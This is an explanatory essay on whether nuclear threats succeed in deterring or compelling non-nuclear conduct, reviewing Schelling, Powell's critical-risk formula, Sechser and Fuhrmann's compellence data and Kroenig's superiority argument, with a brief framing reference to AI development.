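# Nuclear Threats Against Non-Nuclear Conduct: The Evidence and What It Implies for AI Development

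## What a nuclear threat against non-nuclear conduct is

During the Cold War, the United States and its NATO allies warned the Soviet Union that they might use nuclear weapons if Soviet tanks invaded West Germany. In October 1962, the United States raised the alert level of its nuclear forces while demanding that the Soviet Union remove the missiles it had already placed in Cuba. In both cases, a government used the prospect of nuclear war to control conduct that fell short of a nuclear attack. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether this works. The question now bears on artificial intelligence, because a government that feared a rival's progress in AI might consider using a nuclear threat to stop it.

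In the broad sense, a state makes a nuclear threat when it signals, through words or military moves, that it may use nuclear weapons against another state if the other does, or fails to do, something specific. Nuclear coercion is the use of such threats to change what the other state does. When the conduct is not nuclear, carrying out the threat means first use, which is using nuclear weapons before the opponent has used any.

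### Deterrence and compellence

The warning about the tanks is deterrence, a threat meant to keep another state from doing something it has not yet done. The demand about the missiles is compellence, a threat meant to make another state act, stop acting or undo what it has done. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguished the two by who has to make the next move. If I park my car across your road to deter you from passing, you decide whether we crash. If you want to compel me to move, you have to drive at me so fast that I believe you can no longer stop.

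The line between deterrence and compellence is less clear than the definitions suggest. The political scientist Todd Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, reports an objection that Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein raised about the American threats that protected Taiwan in the 1950s. These looked like deterrence to Washington, but to Beijing they looked like an attempt to make China accept the division of its own country. Sechser classifies threats by the material facts on the ground. A threat meant to change those facts is compellent, and a threat meant to preserve them is deterrent, even if they are only a week old. A state that seizes an island and then warns others off is therefore deterring. This rule makes cases comparable, but it deliberately leaves out the target's own idea of the status quo, which is what matters if compellence is hard partly because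 the target feels robbed.

Schelling also noticed a middle case, a threat to make someone stop an activity already under way, such as a blockade or a series of overflights. It sounds like deterrence ("don't do that"), but it is much like compellence because the other side has to change its behavior and the threatener may have to act first.

### Why compellence should be harder

Schelling's first reason is timing. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and ideally is never carried out. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. The deadline must leave the target enough time to physically comply, but not so much that it has no reason to. The logic is persuasive, but governments do not seem to follow it. Sechser found that compellent threats rarely include an explicit deadline, apparently because leaders like to keep their options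 open, and he treats the value of deadlines as something to test.

Compellent and deterrent threats also differ in how easily the target can trust the threatener's promise. Any threat contains a promise that the threatener will hold off if the target complies. In deterrence, the target can see the promise being kept each day that it complies and is not attacked. A state facing a compellent threat, such as a demand to withdraw its missiles, has no such record to rely on and must trust that another demand won't follow. The political scientist Barry Posen, whose argument Sechser summarizes, held that giving in to a compellent threat, unlike giving in to a deterrent one, does invite more compellent threats.

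Compliance is also humiliating in a way that restraint is not. The Soviet Union could deny that it had ever meant to invade Western Europe, but it could not plausibly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Other scholars in Sechser's survey add that people fight harder to keep what they have than to get something new.

The difference in visibility affects the evidence as well as the target's pride. Successful compellence produces a visible change, such as ships turning around or troops leaving. If deterrence succeeds, nothing happens, but nothing would have happened either if the other side had never been tempted to act. Schelling conceded that, for this reason, nobody can be sure whether NATO deterred the Soviet Union. Finding few clear deterrent successes therefore does not show that deterrence fails.

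Compellence is still possible. In Schelling's reading, the American naval blockade of Cuba worked as well as it did because it shared a feature with deterrence. Once the ships were in place, the navy could wait, and the Soviet government had to decide whether its freighters would sail on.

### The problem of credibility

Credibility is the degree to which the target believes the threatener would carry out the threat. The strategist Daniel Ellsberg argued in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first delivered in 1959, that threats in general are inherently somewhat implausible because carrying them out would harm the threatener too. With nuclear weapons, that harm can far outweigh the tanks, the island or whatever else is in dispute.

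One such harm is retaliation. Suppose both states have assured retaliation, meaning each could strike back with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Robert Powell (2003) asks how either state could believably threaten an attack that would end in its own destruction, and why the two arsenals do not cancel each other out.

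A target with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector cannot retaliate in kind, so the threatener has to worry about how other states would respond. In *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, George Perkovich (2026) describes how governments turn the taboo on nuclear use into a counter-threat, promising sanctions and perhaps heavier conventional attack on whoever breaks it. It is uncertain how much this restrains a desperate government. Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser, in work discussed below, point out that nuclear powers have almost never had vital interests at stake in a way that would test the taboo.

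A nuclear threat is harder to believe when it is meant to protect another country. Schelling observed that no one doubted the United States would defend California, but some Frenchmen very much doubted that it would defend France. Deterring an attack on an ally or partner is called extended deterrence. NATO's threat against Soviet tanks was largely of this kind, since an American president would have been risking American cities to protect European ones.

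The credibility problem is worse for compellence. A deterrent threat can be horrific because nobody has to carry it out if it works. To compel, the threatener often has to start inflicting the punishment before the target complies and continue until it does, so it needs a punishment it can bear to begin. A blockade meets this requirement, but a nuclear strike mostly does not.

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat credible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational. Schelling granted that appearing irrational sometimes works, but doubted that a government with a reputation for responsibility could keep up that appearance.

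### Brinkmanship and critical risk

Schelling's answer was to threaten a *risk* of war rather than war itself. In this strategy, called brinkmanship, a state deliberately raises the shared risk of nuclear war so that the other side gives way first. Its leader doesn't have to promise to launch a nuclear strike. The state only has to enter a confrontation that neither side fully controls, in which a nervous commander or a misread radar screen could start a war that nobody chose. In *We Haven’t Got But One More Day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) write that the risk has to be high enough to deter the adversary and low enough to be acceptable to the state creating it. Conventional fighting can create such a risk. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models two states quarreling over something that neither would launch a deliberate nuclear strike to keep, but that both might fight over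 conventionally, knowing that the fight could escalate.

How much risk will a state accept? Powell's answer needs only three numbers. Let *w* be what the state gains by prevailing, *s* what it loses by submitting, and *d* what it loses if the crisis ends in nuclear war. If it could win for certain by running a probability *r* of war, its expected payoff would be *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*. Submitting gives it −*s*. Set the two equal, solve for *r*, and the result is the state's critical risk, the highest probability of nuclear war it will accept rather than concede:

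R = (w + s) / (w + d)

Critical risk is the value of the stake divided by the harm from war. The value of the stake is how much worse giving in is than winning, and the harm from war is how much worse war is than winning.

Suppose a threatener would gain 2 units by getting its way, lose nothing by dropping the demand, and end up 98 units worse off after a nuclear war. Its stake is 2, and war would leave it 100 units worse off than getting its way, so it will accept up to a 2 percent risk of war. The target would gain nothing new by holding out, lose 5 units by complying, and lose 100 in a war, so it will accept up to 5 percent. As the crisis drags on and the risk climbs past 2 percent, the threatener has reason to quit, but the target does not and holds out.

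Both sides face an equally large catastrophe here, so the difference in their stakes decides the result. To reverse that result without caring more about its demand, the threatener would have to reduce its own loss from war to below 40 units or raise the target's above 250.

The units are invented, of course, and nobody can read such numbers off a real crisis. There are also some subtler reasons not to treat the formula as a forecast:

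- Critical risk is a ceiling, which a state would go up to only if it were sure of winning at that price. In one of Powell's illustrations, a state with a ceiling of 10 percent actually runs a risk of about 1.5 percent, because holding out a little longer buys it only a somewhat better chance.
- If both governments knew the figures in the example, there would be no crisis. The threatener would see that it was going to lose and would keep quiet. In Powell's model crises arise only when it is unclear which side is more determined.
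- Under that uncertainty the more determined state can lose. Powell's earlier model, in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, even has cases where greater resolve makes a state less likely to prevail.
- Perkovich thinks that leaders who invoke nuclear weapons are playing on fear more than on anyone's calculation of risk. Dread of nuclear war may move people in ways that multiplying a probability by a cost does not capture.

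Still, the fraction helps show where researchers disagree. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, describe a debate between "skeptics" and "coercionists" and add a position of their own. The skeptics think nuclear compellence nearly always fails, mostly because the threatener's fraction is tiny. In their view, the threatener seldom has much at stake, usually has conventional forces that could do the job, and would suffer further harm from an international backlash. The coercionists focus on the bottom of the fraction. They argue that a state with more warheads than its opponent can run more risk because it can inflict more damage than it would suffer. Downes and Glaser say that governments make these comparisons before a crisis gets serious, and that the obviously weaker party tends to drop out. Those who remain are closely matched, so observers can't predict who will give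 way from the stakes and arsenals visible beforehand, unless the nuclear threat came as a surprise.

### Owning the weapons and threatening to use them

Much of that disagreement is over what counts as a threat. Nuclear-armed states keep forces ready in peacetime, and anyone planning a major attack on one of them has to take those forces into account. Perkovich calls this general deterrence, and it requires no announcement. This does not mean that every dispute involving a nuclear-armed state contains a nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser object that coercionist studies assume it does, and so include many crises in which nuclear weapons played no part. They require both a demand that the target change the status quo and a threat to use a nuclear weapon if it refuses, although either may be tacit.

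Perkovich sorts the things leaders say and do into four grades, two of words and two of actions:

- An allusion refers to one's nuclear weapons and the damage they could do, without any specific or imminent threat of use. Donald Trump's message to Kim Jong Un in January 2018, about having the bigger nuclear button, is an example.
- An expressed threat is an official statement which, together with gestures or preparations, conveys that the state may use nuclear weapons imminently unless the adversary holds back or changes course.
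- A gesture is a move with nuclear forces that the state wants others to detect. In March 2022 Emmanuel Macron sent two extra nuclear-armed submarines to sea, so that three of France's four were out at once. France did not announce it, but Macron meant Russian officials to notice.
- Preparation means actual steps toward use, such as taking warheads out of storage, mounting them on missiles and moving the missiles to launch points.

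The physical grades are easy to confuse. Bombers leaving their bases might be preparing to attack, putting on a show, or getting out of the way of an enemy first strike. A government that really meant to strike would probably try to hide it, so Perkovich counts secrecy as a sign of gravity, along with rarity and the involvement of actual nuclear weapons. Perkovich grades words by whether the speaker can order a launch, whether there is a clear demand, whether the state's losses meet its own stated criteria for nuclear use, and whether the state needs to act at once. These grades measure how serious the sender was, not whether the target gave way, which Perkovich considers much harder to code.

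The number of nuclear threats counted depends heavily on the definition. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security advisor, wrote that the United States made no nuclear threats between 1962 and 1984. The political scientist Richard Betts, who counts any official suggestion that nuclear weapons may be used if a dispute is not settled acceptably, finds American threats in 1973 and 1980. Counts differ even more for the war in Ukraine. Voice of America reported 135 Russian nuclear threats up to December 2024, while Perkovich accepts only one as more than an allusion.

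## The case that nuclear weapons deter but do not compel

Sechser and a fellow political scientist, Matthew Fuhrmann, have made the fullest statistical case for the skeptics' side. They accept that nuclear weapons help a state defend itself, but deny that the weapons help it make others hand something over or change a policy, even when the other side has no nuclear weapons. They first set out the argument in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and expanded it in a 2017 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*.

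### Why the threats should fail

In their theory, a compellent threat is more likely to work if the threatener could seize what is in dispute, because the target then has little to gain by fighting for it. It is also more likely to work if the threatener could punish the target without much harm to itself, because the target then has reason to expect the punishment. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited both to seizing what is in dispute and to punishing a target without much harm to the threatener.

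Sechser and Fuhrmann illustrate this with Kashmir, which Pakistan and India both claim. Pakistan could hardly take the territory by launching a nuclear attack on the Indian forces there, since that would kill people with ethnic and religious ties to Pakistan and might leave parts of the land uninhabitable. It could instead threaten to destroy New Delhi, but carrying out that threat might bring sanctions, isolation, new nuclear programs among its neighbors and even military intervention. Pakistan has lived without Kashmir for decades, so India can reasonably doubt that Pakistan would risk these consequences to gain it.

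India could also retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the theory doesn't depend on that. Sechser and Fuhrmann think the backlash alone would usually make the threat not credible, so they expect nuclear threats to fail against non-nuclear states too.

States can often get the same result by less drastic means, too. In *Standoffs*, their chapter on crisis bargaining, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) point out that Britain might have used nuclear weapons against Egyptian formations near the Suez Canal in 1956, but it already had enough conventional force. In Afghanistan in 2001, nuclear weapons would not have helped the United States find Osama bin Laden.

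Schelling proposed brinkmanship as a remedy for threats that lack credibility. Sechser and Fuhrmann grant that it could work in principle, but they argue that leaders are rarely willing to give up control of events, as brinkmanship requires.

### What the dataset counts

If the theory is right, nuclear-armed states should compel others no more often than non-nuclear states do. Testing this requires a list of compellent threats made by both kinds of state, and Sechser and Fuhrmann thought the standard lists of crises were unsuitable. By their account, about 85 percent of the entries in International Crisis Behavior, a widely used database, contain no coercive threat. For example, in the 1964 hostage crisis in the Congo, American aircraft carried the Belgian rescuers and the Soviet Union denounced the rescue. Neither country had demanded anything of the other, but the database records a victory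 for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union.

They used Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats dataset instead. It contains 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which one or more states demanded a material change from another state and threatened military force if it refused. The demand had to be explicit, but states could convey the threat verbally or through troop movements or exercises. Sechser leaves out threats between states already at war and threats against rebels or terrorist groups. He keeps apparent bluffs, because an insincere threat is often obvious only in hindsight. Some demands came from several states at once, so the 210 episodes make 242 dyads, each pairing one challenger (the state making the threat) with one target.

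The dataset records threats of military force. Most were not nuclear threats, though some came from states that had nuclear weapons. The main test therefore measures whether having nuclear weapons makes a state's threats more effective, not whether threatening to use them does.

Sechser codes the target's compliance as full, partial or none. A separate variable records whether the challenger got what it wanted by force. In 1990, for example, Iraq refused to leave Kuwait and the American-led coalition then drove it out, so the threat failed even though the war succeeded. The book's main definition of success is stricter than full compliance, because the target has to meet every demand voluntarily and the challenger must not have used force to get its way.

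This changes the success rate. In his 2011 article, Sechser found full compliance in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41 percent, while the book puts the rate at a little over 30 percent. For example, the Soviet demand in 1968 that Czechoslovakia reverse its political reforms is a success in the article because Czechoslovakia complied, but a failure in the book because it complied only after minor combat.

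### What the comparison found

Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded ten times, a success rate that rounds to 20 percent whether they made 49 threats or 51. A footnote in *Standoffs* gives 49 nuclear-armed challengers, but the chapter's lists of successes and failures contain 51 threats, of which 41 failed. The lists have only 50 lines because one line covers two South African threats against Botswana. The chapter does not explain the difference between the totals. It may come from the dating of arsenals, since Sechser mentions that two standard sources disagree slightly about when Israel, India and Pakistan acquired the bomb.

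Dividing the ten successes by all 210 episodes, as some reviewers have done, gives a misleading rate of under 5 percent, because states without nuclear weapons made most of the threats.

Sechser and Fuhrmann ran regressions to estimate how each of several factors changes the probability that a threat succeeds. They controlled for the balance of conventional power, the history of conflict between the two states, the stakes (treating disputes over territory or leadership as more serious than disputes over policy), and whether the challenger mobilized or displayed its forces. That last control could hide a real nuclear effect if nuclear weapons make states more willing to mobilize or display forces, so they reran the models without it and got similar results.

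| Comparison | Success rate with the nuclear advantage | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed challengers against non-nuclear challengers, raw rates | 20% | 32% |
| Nuclear-armed challengers facing non-nuclear targets against all other threats, raw rates | 16% | 33% |
| Nuclear-armed challengers against non-nuclear challengers, regression estimate | 29% | 41% |
| The same comparison for non-nuclear targets only, regression estimate | 24% | 40% |

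Nuclear-armed states do worse in every row, but the 12-point gap in the third row is not statistically significant. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore conclude only that they can find no advantage from having nuclear weapons, not that the weapons make threats less effective.

Larger arsenals did not help either. Success was unrelated to the challenger's warhead count, which side had more warheads, and the ratio or difference between the two arsenals. The results did not change when successes included cases where the challenger used limited force that killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side, or when they also included compliance with any one of the demands.

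Sechser and Fuhrmann report similar results when they exclude all cases before 1945. Those cases include the many demands that Germany and Japan made on weaker neighbors in the 1930s, which could inflate the non-nuclear group's success rate.

They also tested whether nuclear weapons make states bolder. Nuclear-armed challengers displayed or mobilized forces in 78 percent of their crises and non-nuclear challengers in 74 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This counts against the idea that nuclear powers win by acting more boldly, although a troop exercise is a much milder step than the nuclear alerts that theories of brinkmanship describe.

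The ten successes are less impressive than they sound because they come from only seven crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann find an implied threat of nuclear attack in only two of those crises, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962. Three of the successes are a single event, the joint demand by the United States, Britain and France in 1994 that Bosnian Serb forces withdraw their heavy artillery from Sarajevo. The other crises include American demands for elections in the Dominican Republic and for the return of Haiti's elected president, and nobody invoked nuclear weapons in either.

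### Territorial disputes and the nuclear episodes

A state might get its way without issuing a threat if its neighbors take its arsenal into account. Archives may hold no record of this, because leaders have little reason to write down what everyone involved already knows. Sechser and Fuhrmann give this as a reason for using statistics, which can show whether states behave differently when nuclear weapons are present.

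The book's second test therefore doesn't require an explicit demand. It covers 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, using a dataset by the political scientists Paul Huth and Todd Allee that contains 1,528 rounds of negotiation. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, Perkovich's 2017 review of the book, reports that nuclear-armed states won concessions at a rate of 35 percent and other states at 36 percent. The book also identifies 23 military confrontations within seven disputes from 1945 to 1995, about 70 percent of which produced no major territorial gain. Sechser and Fuhrmann found little sign that states challenged their neighbors more often after acquiring nuclear weapons.

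I find this the more persuasive test of whether nuclear arsenals exert pressure even when no one makes a threat, because it counts concessions made without one. It still misses disputes that never began because one side thought it had no chance.

Sechser and Fuhrmann then examine 19 episodes in which leaders used, or supposedly used, nuclear threats or alerts to coerce. Nine are failures. Many people regard the other ten as successes, but in each Sechser and Fuhrmann see some doubt, and often a lot, about whether nuclear weapons produced the result. They find hardly any evidence of successful nuclear blackmail since the collapse of the Soviet Union.

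*Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* groups ten of the 19 cases together because they are reputed to be successes, and then tests whether they were. Joe Petrucelli's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly mistakenly counts all ten as successes. That would be a success rate of 53 percent, far better than the 20 percent in the dataset, and would undermine the book's thesis.

### Objections to the evidence

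The main objections come from *Roundtable XI-15* (2020), organized by H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians and political scientists. In it, Trager, Beardsley and colleagues praise the book but question how much its evidence can prove.

Dan Reiter argues that the evidence is thin because states have made very few overt nuclear threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that they studied hundreds of threats and disputes, and that no theory they know of requires the threat to be explicit. They tested whether nuclear superiority, or even mere possession, gives a state leverage because that is what their opponents claim. This is a good answer to those opponents, but a government that wants to know whether an *explicit* nuclear threat would work still has to rely mostly on the 19 episodes.

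Kyle Beardsley objects that failing to find an effect is different from showing that there is none. Sechser and Fuhrmann did not answer this in their response, but the raw numbers allow a rough check. If we treat every threat as independent, the 95 percent range for the nuclear effect runs from about 25 percentage points worse to about 1 point better, which would leave very little room for a large benefit. The true range is wider because the threats are not all independent, as the triple-counted demand over Sarajevo shows. Even a wider range would not account for any tendency of nuclear-armed states to make harder demands.

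Beardsley raises that problem as well. A state that gains bargaining power may simply ask for more, in which case it could fail as often as before while getting more when it succeeds. Sechser and Fuhrmann have several replies:

- Nuclear-armed challengers made demands over territory or leadership 51 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for non-nuclear challengers. By this measure they were asking for less.
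- They had no consistent advantage in either high-stakes or low-stakes crises when the authors examined the two separately.
- A model that estimates both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat succeeds gave much the same result.
- Some states acquired nuclear weapons in the middle of a dispute. Any concession that followed would be visible, whereas a neighbor that gave way before a dispute began would never enter the data.

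They acknowledge that none of these fully solves the problem. The measure of stakes is especially crude. It classifies the demand that Afghanistan's Taliban government hand over bin Laden as low stakes because the demand concerns policy, even though the Taliban preferred war to complying.

Beardsley also points out that states choose whether to build nuclear weapons. If the states that build them had already struggled to coerce others, the comparison is unfair. Sechser and Fuhrmann call this a novel suggestion worth exploring, but they doubt it fits the history. They think China and North Korea sought the bomb mainly out of fear of nuclear blackmail, and that the British, French, Israeli, South African and Indian programs do not look like responses to failed coercion.

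It can also be unclear who was coercing whom. The dataset treats the United States as the challenger in the Cuban missile crisis. Beardsley notes that one could start the story before the missiles arrived and conclude that the Soviet Union coerced the United States into removing its own missiles from Turkey and giving assurances about Cuba's government. Sechser's rules exclude this reading because the Soviet Union never made a compellent demand. It tried to install the missiles secretly and present them as an accomplished fact. The rule is consistent, but it means the dataset cannot be used to measure how much states gain by acting first and relying on their arsenals to discourage a response.

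In Sechser's 2011 data, challengers succeeded 36 percent of the time when they outspent their targets militarily and 60 percent of the time when they did not. Matthew Kroenig, who finds that the side with more warheads tends to win nuclear crises, cited this pattern in an exchange with Sechser and Fuhrmann on the blog Duck of Minerva and argued that the coding must be biased in favor of weak states. Sechser's explanation is that targets have more reason to stand firm against a powerful challenger because their reputation is more at stake. Strong states may also take on harder cases. If so, the poor record of nuclear-armed challengers could partly reflect the difficulty of those cases rather than weak threats.

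### When a nuclear threat might work

Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book is somewhat inconsistent about how far its claim goes. Its concluding chapter, "Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality," states flatly that nuclear blackmail does not work. Reiter noticed that elsewhere they say only that it rarely works, and asked which they meant. He compared nuclear coercion to a fire axe behind glass, a tool that is still useful in narrow and dire circumstances.

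In their roundtable response, Sechser and Fuhrmann agreed that such circumstances are possible and named three conditions:

- **Exceptional stakes.** The issue must be of the highest national importance to the threatener, such as its territorial integrity or the survival of its regime.
- **Insufficient conventional power.** A state that cannot reach its goal with ordinary forces has more reason to use nuclear weapons. For this reason a Pakistani threat might be more believable than an American one.
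- **Low costs of first use.** If leaders came to believe that using nuclear weapons would provoke little international backlash, threats to use them would become more credible.

They present the stakes as a requirement and the other two more as things that would help. Their example is a war in which Indian troops have broken through Pakistan's defenses and are marching on Islamabad. India would have to take a Pakistani nuclear threat against New Delhi seriously. But this is very close to deterrence, because Pakistan would be defending its existence, and they cite the prospect of such a threat as a reason India is unlikely to invade. The exception they concede most readily therefore gives a state little reason to expect that it could compel a change its survival doesn't depend on.

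Reiter would widen the exception. He argues that a demand to restore the status quo is more credible than one for something new, and imagines the United States using a nuclear threat to reverse a North Korean attack on South Korea or an Iranian attack in the Persian Gulf. The stakes would be high and the backlash probably mild. On Sechser and Fuhrmann's account, though, American conventional strength would still weaken the threat. Their list of failures also includes two roughly similar demands, Britain's to Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982 and the coalition's to Iraq over Kuwait in 1990. Neither failure is conclusive, because the target mainly had to fear conventional force.

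The third condition may matter most. Nina Tannenwald, who has written a history of the nuclear taboo, argues that the theory depends mainly on the expected backlash, and Perkovich largely agrees. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that states might punish nuclear use even if they did not regard it as illegitimate, simply to discourage the next blackmailer.

If backlash explains so much, it should weaken some deterrent threats too. Tannenwald points to Egypt and Syria, which attacked nuclear-armed Israel in 1973, and to Iraq, which fired missiles at Israel and at American troops in 1991. Sechser and Fuhrmann concede that their theory may extend beyond compellence, but they leave the question to later research. They cannot settle it with their dataset, which contains no deterrent threats. They have therefore tested the claim about compellence much more thoroughly than the claim about deterrence.

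## The case that nuclear superiority wins crises

Other political scientists have studied which side wins international crises, and several have concluded that nuclear weapons help a great deal. They disagree with Sechser and Fuhrmann partly because they include any crisis between states that meet their criteria, whether or not anyone made a compellent threat.

*Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) covers crises from 1945 to 2000 and uses the International Crisis Behavior database, which Sechser and Fuhrmann considered unsuitable. Kyle Beardsley later reviewed Sechser and Fuhrmann's book. Downes and Glaser count 79 dyads in the study, from 36 crises, that included at least one nuclear-armed state.

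A state should give way sooner if it expects more harm from a crisis. Beardsley and Asal point out that nuclear weapons affect that expected harm in two opposite ways, by making all-out war more destructive but less likely. If, hypothetically, they made war ten times as destructive but one-twentieth as likely, the expected harm would fall by half. So we can't tell from theory alone whether a nuclear-armed opponent is more frightening to face in a crisis.

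In the data, nuclear-armed states were more likely to win crises against opponents without nuclear weapons, and these crises tended to be shorter than those between two non-nuclear states. The advantage weakened or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons.

A state counts as prevailing if it wins concessions or if its opponent drops a demand. A nuclear-armed state therefore prevails when it refuses to hand over a province and its neighbor stops asking. Sechser and Fuhrmann would expect that too, since they accept that nuclear weapons help a state defend what it has. The finding is good evidence that nuclear-armed states do well against non-nuclear ones, but weaker evidence that they can make those states change their behavior.

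### Why the side with more warheads might accept more risk

Downes and Glaser call Beardsley and Asal "absolutists" for looking only at whether each side has nuclear weapons, while "relativists" compare the sizes of the arsenals. The leading relativist is Matthew Kroenig, who set out his theory in a 2013 article and expanded it in a 2018 book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*.

Kroenig begins by asking why the United States has kept thousands of nuclear weapons for decades when, he estimates, a few dozen on submarines or other hard-to-destroy platforms would assure retaliation. The United States has also planned to use its weapons against enemy nuclear forces as well as in retaliation. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this strategy was illogical. Kroenig thinks US officials understood something that academics had missed.

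He accepts Schelling's and Powell's account of brinkmanship but adds that a state will run more risk if it would suffer less in a nuclear war. A larger arsenal can reduce that suffering because it gives the state more warheads to destroy enemy weapons before they are launched. It also gives the enemy more weapons to target, which leaves the enemy fewer warheads to use against cities.

Nuclear superiority lowers a state's harm from war, which is the denominator in the critical-risk formula. Suppose two states each have 10 units at stake, and war would leave each 200 units worse off than winning. Both will accept up to a 5 percent risk of war. If one builds enough missiles to destroy much of the other's arsenal on the ground, cutting its own harm from war to 100 units, its ceiling rises to 10 percent while its opponent's stays at 5. It can now hold out at levels of risk that its opponent won't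 accept, even though it cares no more about the dispute.

Kroenig compares this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. He expects the driver of the smaller car to give way, although both drivers would suffer terribly in a collision. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25*, a 2019 forum on the book by Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, T. Negeen Pegahi, a strategy scholar at the US Naval War College, asks why a driver would be more willing to die because the repair bill would be smaller. Her objection assumes that a crash kills both drivers, which Kroenig disputes.

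Even if Kroenig is right, superiority might not make a state safer. Charles Glaser reviewed the book for the same forum and later wrote *Compelling with the Bomb* with Downes. He cites a result from Powell's work on missile defense that a less vulnerable United States would be more resolved, would press harder in crises, and could end up more likely to suffer a nuclear attack.

### The test on 52 dyads

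*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) tested the theory on 52 dyads from 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Kroenig took the crises from the International Crisis Behavior dataset and counted a country as a nuclear state from its first nuclear test, which was 1960 for France and 2006 for North Korea. He coded a state as winning if it achieved its basic goals.

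He measured superiority both by whether a state had more warheads than its opponent and by its share of the two sides' combined warheads. States with more warheads were more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional military strength and for the way states select themselves into nuclear crises. He also found some evidence that the political stakes affect who wins. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of the 2018 book, he reports that the superior state was over ten times more likely than the inferior state to achieve its basic goals.

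That is a very large effect, but we can't tell from a ratio how often superior states win. A rise from 4 to 40 percent and a rise from 9 to 90 percent are both tenfold. Other scholars have since reanalyzed Kroenig's data, and a Carnegie Endowment (2023) review of the record concludes that superiority has often failed to bring its promised advantages.

Pegahi doubts that warhead counts measure the right thing. In her example, a country of a billion people expects 34 million casualties in a nuclear war and its opponent, a country of 100 million, expects 33 million. By absolute numbers the smaller country has the advantage, although it would lose a third of its people and the larger one only about 3 percent. Kroenig replies that warheads are a stand-in for vulnerability to nuclear war, and that a detailed simulation would nearly always show the same side to be superior. He also controlled for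 population, which made no significant difference.

His reply is reasonable for lopsided pairs such as the United States and North Korea. But Pegahi's example shows a gap between the theory and the measure. In the critical-risk formula, each state weighs its own losses against its own stake, and comparing the two sides' casualties is only a rough measure of that tradeoff.

Glaser's complaint is about which crises belong in the data. He would remove five of the American-Soviet ones because nuclear war was too remote a prospect to affect anyone's decisions:

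- the Congo in 1964
- the Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba, in 1970
- the war in Angola in 1975
- the Able Archer episode of 1983
- the 1984 dispute over MiG-21 fighters and Nicaragua

Kroenig answers that removing the mild crises would bias the test. If his theory is right, a weaker state will often foresee that it would lose a contest of risk and back down at once. Those crises would stay mild because of the nuclear balance, and a researcher who kept only the dangerous ones would miss that effect.

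This is a fair point about crises in which one side backed down, but it doesn't justify including a case like the Congo, where neither superpower had demanded anything of the other. Keeping a mild crisis in the data would require some sign that the loser had wanted more and given it up.

Kroenig also looked for evidence that leaders reason as his theory predicts. During the Cuban missile crisis, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that the United States had the strategic advantage and that "this is no time to run scared." Kroenig regards such statements as close to a smoking gun, and Taylor was not trying to impress Moscow, since the memo was private. Pegahi counts four quotations in Kroenig's account of the crisis and says that only one shows an American leader referring to an American nuclear advantage. Two others are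 American guesses about Soviet thinking. One general's confidence shows that the argument was available to the president, but not that it decided his choices.

The theory is worse at predicting who starts crises than who wins them. Pakistan sent forces into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, and China began the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, although each was the weaker nuclear power. Kroenig concedes that these cases go against his expectations, but says his theory is about probabilities and that the stronger side still achieved its basic goals in both.

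### Whether extra warheads matter once both sides can destroy each other

Kroenig's most distinctive claim is that nuclear superiority helps even under mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side could destroy the other's society after absorbing an attack. Glaser accepts that the nuclear balance matters when this condition is absent, because one warhead does far more damage than none, and ten do far more than one. He therefore expects the United States to have a bargaining advantage over North Korea, and says strategists have long understood why.

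Glaser thinks the logic fails for very large attacks. Kroenig estimates damage by counting the warheads that would land, the cities they would hit and the people they would kill. Glaser argues that these counts leave out most of the damage from tens, and certainly hundreds, of nuclear explosions on major cities and transport hubs. Fire and fallout would kill many who survived the blasts. Without its power grid, communications and ports, a modern economy might never recover, and smoke could cool the climate for years. If the first few hundred warheads had already done this, several hundred more would add little damage.

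In the earlier example, suppose superiority cuts a state's harm from war only from 200 units to 190. Its ceiling rises from 5 percent to about 5.3 percent. An opponent that cared a fifth more about the dispute would have a ceiling of 6 percent and could outlast it. If superiority reduces harm this little, a small difference in stakes would matter more than a large nuclear advantage.

Kroenig replies that millions of people would survive even the attacks Glaser describes, and that officials have a duty to protect them. He asks why the damage should stop mattering at tens or hundreds of warheads rather than at some other number. He also disputes the climate effect, citing modeling from 2018 that did not find a nuclear winter. Finally, he asks how much risk leaders would run past that point if they were indifferent to further damage. He argues that it can't be zero, because the superpowers ran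 some risk throughout the Cold War.

If the harm from war levels off at 200 units, a state with a stake of 10 will still accept up to a 5 percent risk of war, and one with a stake of 20 will accept up to 10 percent. The risk a state will accept then depends on its stake and no longer on the number of warheads, as Glaser believes.

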